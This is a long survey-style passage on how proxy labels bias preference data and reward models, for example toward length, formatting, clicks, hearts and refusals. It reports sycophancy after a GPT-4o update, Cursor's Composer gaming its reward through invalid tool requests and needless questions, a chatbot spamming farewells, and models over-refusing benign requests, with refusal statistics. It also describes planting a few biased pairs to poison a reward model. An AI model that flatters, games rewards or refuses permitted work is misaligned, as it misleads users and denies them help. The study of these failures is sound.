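Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, labelled pairs of solutions by length alone. They used two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, which they call R1-Distill and R1-Preview, and maths problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic) and the harder MATH. Each model wrote two solutions to each training problem, and the researchers marked the shorter one as chosen whether or not it was correct.

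They trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead. Su and colleagues set $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$.

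Average length fell by about 30 to 60 per cent. Accuracy fluctuated during training but, according to Su and colleagues, stayed within an acceptable range. The rule is a crude label for correctness, which leaves the question of why it did so little harm.

Part of the explanation is that most pairs gave no information about correctness. Su and colleagues had earlier sampled ten solutions to each problem. A pair can compare a right answer with a wrong one only if the model solves the problem in some samples and fails in others.

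| Model and problems | Average tokens, correct solutions | Average tokens, incorrect solutions | Problems with both right and wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Preview, GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | 32% |
| R1-Preview, MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | 19% |
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 667 | 842 | 66% |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | 42% |

On about four-fifths of MATH problems, R1-Preview's ten solutions were either all right or all wrong. Pairs of solutions to those problems nearly always tie on correctness, so the label reflects only length.

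In the remaining pairs, the shorter solution was often more likely to be correct. The table's averages can't establish this because they mix easy and hard problems, but Su and colleagues also ranked the ten solutions to each problem by length. The shortest solutions were the most accurate for R1-Preview on MATH, the second-shortest in two other cases, and the fourth-shortest for R1-Distill on GSM8K.

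A length limit probably strengthened the pattern. The models could write at most about 8,000 tokens per solution when generating the training data. A solution that hit the limit had no final answer, so it was both long and wrong. The rule may therefore have worked partly as a check on whether the model finished.

Much of the saving came from incorrect solutions, though correct ones also shrank by 10 to 25 per cent. The result depends on these models' tendency to fail by writing too much. A model that fails by skipping steps would write short wrong solutions, and the same rule would favour them. Su and colleagues saw some of this on the hardest problems, where the models sometimes wrote less than was needed.

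### A format filter on one side only

Sun and colleagues built search data from pairs of larger and smaller models, always choosing the larger model's response. A search agent has to put each query between special tags so that a program can find and run it. Sun and colleagues discarded badly formatted responses from the larger model but kept the smaller model's as examples of what to avoid. This one-sided filter tied format to the label, because only rejected responses could contain formatting errors.

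After the filter removed pairs, 7,997 of the 8,000 questions remained for the Search-R1 models but only 7,121 for the Llama 3.2 models, a loss of 11 per cent.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the larger model's responses and 30 per cent of the smaller model's are badly formatted, independently of each other. Before filtering, only the larger model's response is badly formatted in 7 per cent of pairs, and only the smaller model's in 27 per cent. So when exactly one response is well formatted, it is the chosen one 79 per cent of the time. After filtering, it is chosen every time, and the best weight on good formatting in the logistic fit, which was finite before, has no upper limit.

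Good formatting is part of the intended criterion here, because a query with a missing tag never reaches the search engine. But the labels are also supposed to teach the student which searches to make. When the rejected response has a broken tag, formatting alone explains the label, and the student learns little about searching from the pair. Dropping pairs in which either response is faulty would avoid this, but it would also remove the examples of bad formatting.

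In preliminary experiments, training the student on such pairs with DPO lowered its share of correctly formatted responses from 97 to 83 per cent. A feature can therefore predict the label perfectly without becoming more common in what the policy writes. This may be because DPO rewards only the gap between two responses, which can widen while both become less probable, along with the tags they share. Sun and colleagues switched to ORPO, which also trains the student to imitate the chosen response, and the share returned to 97 per cent.

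### How far judged labels lean

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets, none of which was meant to reward length. WebGPT has answers to open-ended questions with human labels, the StackExchange dataset has answers labelled by upvotes, and RLCD has helpfulness pairs labelled by the instruction the model received. In all three, the longer response was chosen in most pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites the range from that study as 56 to 63 per cent.

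These datasets are old, and not every dataset favours longer responses. In the one analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Similar averages don't rule out a bias towards length, however, because the chosen response could be slightly longer in 60 per cent of pairs and much shorter in the rest.

Recent votes show a clearer preference for formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 comparisons of 116 models on the French government site described in *compar:IA*. It fits a Bradley–Terry model with terms for each language model and for five kinds of formatting. Using one standard deviation more bold than the competing response is associated with 19.0 per cent higher odds of winning, and the same difference in lists with 6.6 per cent higher odds. If the two responses are otherwise evenly matched, the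 one with more bold wins about 54 per cent of votes, and the one with more lists about 52 per cent.

Analysing each kind of formatting alone raises the figures to 27.0 per cent for bold and 16.8 per cent for lists, because responses with lists also tend to have bold text. More than half of the apparent advantage of lists therefore comes from other formatting that appears with them. The term for each language model controls for better models using more bold, but a model may still use more bold in its better answers.

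### From a small lean to a strong preference

A reward model can greatly amplify a bias of this size. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, response length and reward had a correlation of 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for StackExchange and 0.67 for RLCD.

They then trained policies against these reward models with PPO and asked how much of the gain in reward came from length. They grouped responses into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. If the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, the average reward within the bands would have risen.

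| Dataset | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| StackExchange | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The StackExchange policy could not lengthen its answers as much because they were already close to the maximum length.

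*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1 per cent of biased data gives a reward model a significant format bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) used the same method. In 0.7 per cent of the training pairs, a bold version of a response was falsely labelled as better than the original, which had identical wording. In another 1.4 per cent, a list was falsely labelled as better than the other response. The trained reward model preferred bold responses in 89.0 per cent of comparisons and lists in 92.5 per cent.

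The planted pairs have such a large effect because their two responses differ only in bold formatting, so the whole update goes to that feature. In an ordinary pair, many features could explain the label, and they share the update. The remaining 98 per cent of the data does little to counteract the planted pairs unless it includes pairs in which the formatted response loses and its content does not explain the loss.

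The design of the experiment makes the effect easy to see, and real annotators rarely compare two copies of the same text. But fixed labeling rules can produce similar pairs by accident. If two models usually give the same short answer and only the larger one puts it in bold, labeling by model size produces pairs that differ only in the bold type.

### Five features tested one at a time

Correlations in ordinary data can't show what a reward model responds to, because long answers also tend to have more headings and more content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested features separately with counterfactual edits, which are rewrites that change one feature and leave the substance alone. They chose five:

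- length, meaning extra words without extra information
- structure, such as turning a paragraph into a list
- jargon, meaning technical terms the question doesn't call for
- sycophancy, such as praising the user's question
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

The test used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The test compared the two rewrites because rewriting can introduce other changes, which would affect only one side of a comparison with the original answer.

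Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these judgements with the scores of four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. The reward models also scored the vague version higher in about 61 per cent of pairs, far more often than people preferred it. They scored the structured version higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people preferred it about as often.

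Similar rates don't guarantee agreement on individual pairs, so the study also reports how often the reward models and the human majority disagreed. For jargon, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Unrelated choices made at the two rates above would differ on about 49 per cent, so the reward models were no better than chance at identifying the cases in which people liked the jargon. For structure, they disagreed on about 13 per cent, but both sides picked the structured version about nine times in ten, so even unrelated choices would differ on only 19 per cent.

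People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs. A developer who switches from a reward model to a language-model judge may therefore replace one bias with another.

The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen, averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. To see where the models' preference for these features came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

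On the edited pairs, where structure was the main difference, people favoured it about as often as the reward model did. In ordinary pairs, differences in content often outweigh structure, so the rise from 65.5 per cent in the training data to 89.5 per cent on the edited pairs need not mean that the reward model exaggerated what it learned. Jargon is better evidence of a learned proxy, because people disliked it when nothing else changed, yet it was slightly more common in chosen responses. This may be because experts and capable models use technical terms when they have something precise to convey.

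The edits are not perfect. The paper's appendix lists the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, presumably because of a copying error. If GPT-4o received that instruction, some of the answers meant to be unstructured may have kept their lists.

### RM-Bench

A reward model's bias toward a format matters most when it overrides a difference in correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures this. In one example, a public reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which is wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

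The benchmark covers chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct response and an incorrect one, usually both written by GPT-4o. For code and maths, Liu and colleagues sampled several solutions and used tests or known answers to find a right and a wrong one. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert a factual error into a correct response, and people checked the result.

GPT-4o then rewrote both responses so that each had a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown (markup for headings, bold text and lists). Pairing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which form three splits.

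| | Incorrect response is concise | Incorrect response is detailed | Incorrect response is detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct response is concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct response is detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct response is detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy split, the correct response has the more elaborate style, so a preference for length or formatting helps a reward model choose it. In the normal split, the styles match. In the hard split, the incorrect response is the more elaborate one, so every comparison is a conflict pair for a reward model that favours elaborate answers. In the chat domain, concise correct responses average 40 tokens and detailed incorrect ones average 406.

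A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data, as a baseline for a method that reweights the training pairs. Averaged over five training runs, it scored 87.6 per cent on the easy split, 70.6 on the normal split and 42.4 on the hard split, where random guessing would average 50.

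By a rough comparison of the three scores, the more elaborate style influenced this reward model somewhat more than correctness did. On the log-odds scale, the scores are 1.96, 0.88 and −0.31. Correctness alone contributes 0.88, while style adds 1.08 when it favours the correct response and subtracts 1.18 when it favours the incorrect one.

The average of the three splits, 66.9 per cent, hides this, because a reward model unaffected by style could have the same average with equal scores on every split. Current reward models can do better than 42.4 per cent. Wang, Donoway and Murfet note that newer ones trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs are much more robust to length and formatting.

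Because the styles come from rewriting, the hard split may not resemble what users encounter. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set built without rewriting. It uses English votes from a public arena and keeps only pairs in which the voter clearly preferred one response but style favored the other. Its criterion is voter preference, whereas RM-Bench's is correctness.

### When format is part of quality

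Length and structure can be part of the intended criterion, as when someone asks how to reset a router and wants numbered steps. Singhal and colleagues concede that longer responses may contain more information. *compar:IA* warns that in open-ended conversations, liking a response's style is hard to separate from genuinely preferring the response.

A list helps when its layout matches the content. Steps to carry out in order, or options to compare on the same points, are easier to follow when each has its own line. Bullet points make an argument harder to follow because they remove the words that connect each sentence to the one before. A list can also suggest effort without helping the reader, as when a writer adds a heading, a bullet point and a bold "Key takeaway" to "The notice period is 60 days".

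An overall preference rate can't distinguish these cases. Suppose annotators favour lists by one point of log-odds for how-to questions and disfavour them by one point for questions that call for an argument. If 80 per cent of the prompts are how-to questions, annotators prefer the list 64 per cent of the time, close to the 65.5 per cent in the Skywork sample. A reward model with a single weight for lists would give them a bonus of 0.57 points on every question, including those where annotators disfavour them. A language model can learn to treat the two kinds of question differently, but only if the data has enough of both.

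Counterfactual edits with human judges provide better evidence, and the results differ for length and structure. In ordinary datasets the longer response usually wins, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges chose the longer version only a third of the time when the extra words added nothing. The datasets and judges differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that people like the information that usually comes with length, and that reward models have learned to give longer responses higher scores regardless of that information.

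Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. On RLCD prompts, a panel of simulated judges preferred the resulting policy's responses to the untrained model's 64 per cent of the time, about the same as for a policy trained on the learned reward (63 per cent). Length alone does not explain this preference, because picking the longest of eight untrained responses won only 52 per cent of the time, although those responses were longer than the length-trained policy's (117 tokens against 98). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model kept the policy from padding its answers, so it reached the target length by being more descriptive.

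The human judgements support the objection for structure, since people preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models did. But the people were instructed to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses", which may have made them care more about layout than a user would. Their preference also doesn't show that the list helped, since a reader may choose it because it looks thorough.

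An experiment could test whether a list helps readers or only signals effort. Half of the readers would get the list and the other half the same content as prose, and then both groups would reset the router or answer questions about the argument. If the list helps, its readers should make fewer mistakes or finish sooner, not just rate it higher. Repeating the test with several types of question would also show where lists stop helping.

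Even useful formatting usually helps only up to a point. Three headings may make a long answer easier to read, but 81 would be too many. Pairs that always favour more of a useful feature don't show where it stops being useful, so a dataset also needs pairs in which the response with too much of it loses.

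## Labels taken from user reactions, refusals and final answers

Some labels record an event instead of a judgement about quality. The event might be a user's click, a refusal by the model, or a match between the last line of a solution and the answer key. These events are easy to log and usually related to quality, but each can also occur when the response is poor.

| Event used as the label | Intended criterion | A case where the two part |
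|---|---|---|
| The user reacts well | The response served the user | A user gives a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan that will lose money |
| The response declines a risky request | The response prevents harm without withholding legitimate help | The model won't tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous to mix |
| The final answer is correct | The reasoning is sound | A solution cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |

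### Clicks and upvotes

In 2023 Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, used clicks to choose subject lines for its emails. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how it built the labels. For each post, one group of users saw the post's opening words as the subject line and another saw a line written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's line won if its click rate was more than 10 per cent higher than that of the opening words, and lost if it was more than 10 per cent lower. Zeng and colleagues dropped the posts in between and those with fewer than 300 emails, which left about 50,000 examples.

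A click shows that a subject line made someone want to read on, but the line may not have told them what the post was about. For one post, ChatGPT's line, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", drew 56 per cent as many clicks as "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". The second line breaks off before saying what the petition is for, so a reader has to open the email to find out. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the marketing tone of ChatGPT's line, which may also have mattered. If the criterion is an informative subject line, this is a conflict pair. However, Nextdoor mainly wanted more engagement, which clicks measure almost directly.

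The reward model picked the winning line 66.85 per cent of the time, only a little better than always picking the opening words, which won about 60 per cent of the comparisons. Still, letting the model choose between the two lines raised the number of user sessions by 1 per cent over always using the opening words, while always using ChatGPT's lines lowered sessions by at least 2.8 per cent.

Nextdoor at least showed both lines to comparable groups, whereas upvotes on a public site have no such control. An answer posted within minutes can collect votes all day, while a better one posted that evening goes unread. Voters also see the current score and may follow it. Pairs labelled by upvotes, like the StackExchange pairs described earlier, can therefore reflect when an answer was posted as well as how good it was.

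### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a response with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million responses to predict these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs because hearts best predicted whether new users stayed, which is itself only a proxy for whether the chatbot served them well. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of responses with hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that a user was still active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up.

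They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

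With the largest weight, the chatbot sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who had not finished. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because users often give hearts at the end of a conversation. A preference pair would have controlled for this timing, since both responses answer the same message, but a heart is given to a single response, so the reward model can credit the response for a heart that the user gave because the conversation was ending.

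Because hearts are rare, the side effects are larger than the percentages suggest. A 28 per cent rise in hearts is about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The same training added about 20,800 responses per million that contained "bye", or 74 for every extra heart. Most users who saw the new behaviour never reacted to it.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The trained chatbots developed a bias towards cheerful farewells, even though Han and colleagues found that the chatbots did not write longer responses.

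### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Its early statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, gives more detail.

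The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A small change in the weights can be enough to make flattery score higher than honest criticism. Suppose the primary reward scores criticism one point above flattery, and the user reward scores flattery three points above criticism. Criticism leads by 0.6 points when the user reward has 10 per cent of the weight, but flattery leads by 0.2 when it has 30 per cent.

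OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI reports no comparison in which only the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changed. That reward could plausibly have contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure its effect.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Those signals normally include thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which the new reward was also meant to improve, so they couldn't show that these reactions were a poor proxy.

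Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers. In its first statement, OpenAI had also said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which would keep user feedback in training but measure it over a longer period.

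Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky. OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. These views are compatible, because developers can use complaints to find problems without using them as a reward. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, then look for what ChatGPT had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The method is less suited to finding flattery, which may leave the user in a better mood.

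Replacing users with a model judge doesn't reliably remove the bias either. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models rank responses according to Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude, which discourage sycophancy. They then fitted a reward to each model's rankings, with a separate weight for each of 89 kinds of behaviour. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

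### Tracing odd behaviour to a reward

Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

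To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same training task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. The reward was meant to favour playfulness, and creature words were an easy way to sound playful.

The reward applied only when the model received the Nerdy instructions, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI suggests that the habit spread further when developers reused the model's outputs as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding tool.

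Rewards can also fail because of what developers leave out of the data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Training therefore penalized failed attempts that used valid requests but never penalized invalid requests, and Composer began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid requests as failures.

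A second fault was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so asking the user a question carried no risk of a penalty. Composer started asking questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never made it worse than editing, even when the request was clear.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such failures are easier to catch with real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. That is plausible when the failure is code that never appears, but less so for GPT-4o's flattery, which users in OpenAI's trial liked.

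### Refusal as a label for safety

User reactions can also penalize justified refusals. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes did this. Filtering its training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to correct it. Safety data can have the opposite problem if refusals are always labeled as the better response.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful requests and, for each one, labels a refusal as chosen and an answer as rejected. Every label is correct, but the data includes no requests for which refusing is the worse choice. A reward model that gives a higher score to "I can't help with that" for any request therefore fits these pairs as well as one that does so only for harmful requests.

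As with abstention when a passage lacks the answer, the better response has to depend on the prompt. Adding harmless requests for which answering is preferred prevents a model from succeeding by giving every refusal a fixed bonus. But if those requests are all about recipes and homework, the model can still succeed by refusing whenever a request contains words like "steal" or "weapon". The harmless requests therefore need to use the same vocabulary as the harmful ones and differ only in purpose.

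Data for safety classifiers can contain a similar shortcut. Feng, Zang and colleagues (*When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026) audited two widely used datasets and found that almost all refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful".

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how refusal training spreads to harmless requests in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6 per cent of the rewritten prompts. After it learned to imitate refusals of the harmful originals, it refused every rewritten prompt. Mixing in harmless requests with helpful answers, at four times the weight, lowered the refusal rate only to 71.4 per cent. Looser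 paraphrases, which shared less with the originals, brought the rate down to 45.4 per cent.

They then compared two sets of harmless training requests. Alpaca is a general collection of about 22,000 examples, while the other set had only 248, made by removing the harm from the harmful prompts.

| Llama 3 after training on refusals and | School maths problems refused | Harmless but risky-sounding requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
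|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| 22,000 general requests | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| 248 matched requests | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The small matched set did far more to prevent needless refusals, but it made the model somewhat less safe. The model still refused well over half of the risky-sounding requests. Xue and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning, not preference pairs, so the size of the effect may differ for DPO. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the test, too, uses the wording of refusal as a proxy and can miss a polite response that never answers the question.

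### How often current models refuse

Refusals are uncommon on ordinary requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three open models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Beam refused 2.3 per cent, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3 per cent. Some refusals may have been correct, because some of the prompts may have been harmful. Beam was less willing to answer harmless requests on topics related to harm, a weakness that an average over general traffic can easily hide.

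Refusal rates on one sensitive subject can be much higher. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts in 91.7 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7 per cent. Each figure comes from only 12 prompts, tried five times each. The cause can't be determined from these rates. It could be preference labels, other training or a deliberate policy of caution about biology.

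A low refusal rate isn't proof of good judgement either, because a model that answers everything avoids needless refusals but also fails to refuse when it should. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent of the trials in the whole benchmark, which includes prompts outside the benign group.

Adjusting the overall preference for answering doesn't solve this. Gaebler and colleagues took prompts where the more helpful of two responses was also the less safe, and raised the reward for fulfilling requests. The trained models became both more helpful and more harmful. Improving helpfulness or safety without giving up the other requires labels that distinguish between requests.

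### Right answers from bad reasoning

A program can check a final answer in a fraction of a second, so many datasets for mathematical reasoning mark a solution with the right answer as chosen and one with a wrong answer as rejected. A correct final answer is the intended criterion if the user only needs the number, but it is a proxy if the aim is to teach reasoning that works on new problems. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, but cancelling the twos in 12/24 gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. In a conflict pair, the chosen solution cancels the sixes, while the rejected one divides correctly but makes a slip in the last line.

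Final answers are a worse proxy for sound reasoning when a bad solution can easily be right by luck. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's solutions have sound reasoning, and 95 per cent of those reach the right answer. On a four-option multiple-choice test, an unsound solution might be right a quarter of the time. Then 28 per cent of the solutions with right answers are unsound. If the developer randomly pairs solutions that have right answers with solutions that have wrong ones, 27 per cent of the pairs compare two unsound solutions, one of which was right by luck. If unsound solutions are right only once in a hundred attempts, as they might be when the answer is a large number, that share of pairs falls to 1.5 per cent.

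### Four combinations of right and wrong

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the correctness of the answer matters. Nemotron-4B wrote solutions to 3,500 maths problems. From these problems they built four sets of preference pairs, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers, and trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO. Nemotron-8B averaged about 71.1 per cent on maths benchmarks before training and between 71.9 and 73.0 per cent afterwards. They also tested it on science and other technical questions that the maths training didn't cover.

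| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Maths | Science and technical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 73.0% (highest) | 57.26% |
| Correct | Correct | between the two extremes | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 71.9% (lowest) | 57.09% |
| Incorrect | Correct | between the two extremes | 56.63% |

The usual labels did best on both kinds of test, so correctness seems to help. But preferring wrong answers to right ones also improved the maths score, which would be surprising if the student mainly learned correctness. One model wrote every solution, so differences between models can't explain the result, as they could for labels based on model size.

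The experiment doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Correct solutions presumably have better reasoning on average, so labels that prefer incorrect solutions should usually favour worse reasoning too. If two datasets contain the same pairs with opposite labels, their first DPO updates are exact opposites, so one dataset penalizes any difference between the responses that the other rewards. A gain that both share must then come from something other than those differences, such as later updates that act on features common to both responses, or from how the researchers measured it.

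Part of every gain could come from the choice of checkpoint. Lee and colleagues kept each model's best-performing checkpoint from shortly before training converged. If they judged performance on the same benchmarks they used to measure the gains, luck would raise the scores. For example, if each checkpoint's score varied at random by about 0.5 points, the best of five independent checkpoints would beat the average by about 0.6 points, even if training had done nothing. The smallest gain in the experiment was 0.8 points. Checkpoints from one run resemble one another, so the actual effect would probably be smaller.

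The experiment also used only one model to write the solutions and one student model, which was already good at maths. A weaker student might depend more on correct labels because it has more wrong answers to unlearn, so the results don't justify ignoring correctness when choosing pairs.

In a separate experiment that looked at reasoning more directly, Lee and colleagues took 16,500 pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. A language-model judge rated both solutions on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in a quality worked about as well as training on all of them, and the coherence of the steps was the most consistent guide for choosing pairs. This doesn't isolate the effect of coherence, because different models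 wrote the two solutions and the 1,000 pairs that differed most in coherence overlapped by 87 per cent with those that differed most in the quality of the overall plan. The experiment would also need a comparison with 5,000 random pairs to show whether the selection mattered or the full set was simply larger than necessary.

One could measure what the answer labels contribute by pairing correct and incorrect solutions from the same model, then training on those pairs with the usual labels, reversed labels or random labels. Every run would have the same number of updates, and repeating each run several times would show how much scores vary by chance. If random labels produced the same gain as the usual ones, the gain would not depend on which solution was marked as chosen.

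## Proxies in the selection of instruction-tuning data

A check on the final answer can also decide which solutions a model imitates. Before preference training, developers usually put a model through *instruction tuning*, using examples that each pair an instruction with a single response. Nothing is marked as rejected. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

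where $D$ is the set of examples, so it raises the probability of every response in $D$, good or bad.

When a developer picks $D$ from a larger pool, keeping an example labels its response as worth imitating. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes this kind of selection for a reasoning model's training data. The developers checked that maths answers were in a box and that code compiled, and they dropped general examples that a language-model judge scored low for helpfulness and safety.

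A filter of this kind acts as a reward. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe instruction tuning as reinforcement learning in which each kept example earns +1 and dropped examples count for nothing. A derivation in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows the link. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts response $y$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the source of the pool. Since $u\ge 1+\log u$ for every positive $u$,

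$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}R\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R\log\pi_\theta]+\text{constant}$$

The left side is the probability that the model writes something the filter would accept. The right side is the instruction-tuning objective on the kept examples, up to scale. The paper defines $R$ as a match with a reference answer, but the argument holds for any filter, including one that only measures length.

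### The longest 1,000 responses

Alpaca is a set of 52,000 instructions with responses from an older OpenAI model. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They compared this model with models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had selected or written by hand. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the longest responses beat the LIMA model on 46.3 per cent of prompts and lost on 28.3 per cent.

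The two ways of selecting examples from Alpaca gave very different results. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of the 1,000 longest examples a score of 3.5 out of 5, below the 4.5 that the scoring method normally requires.

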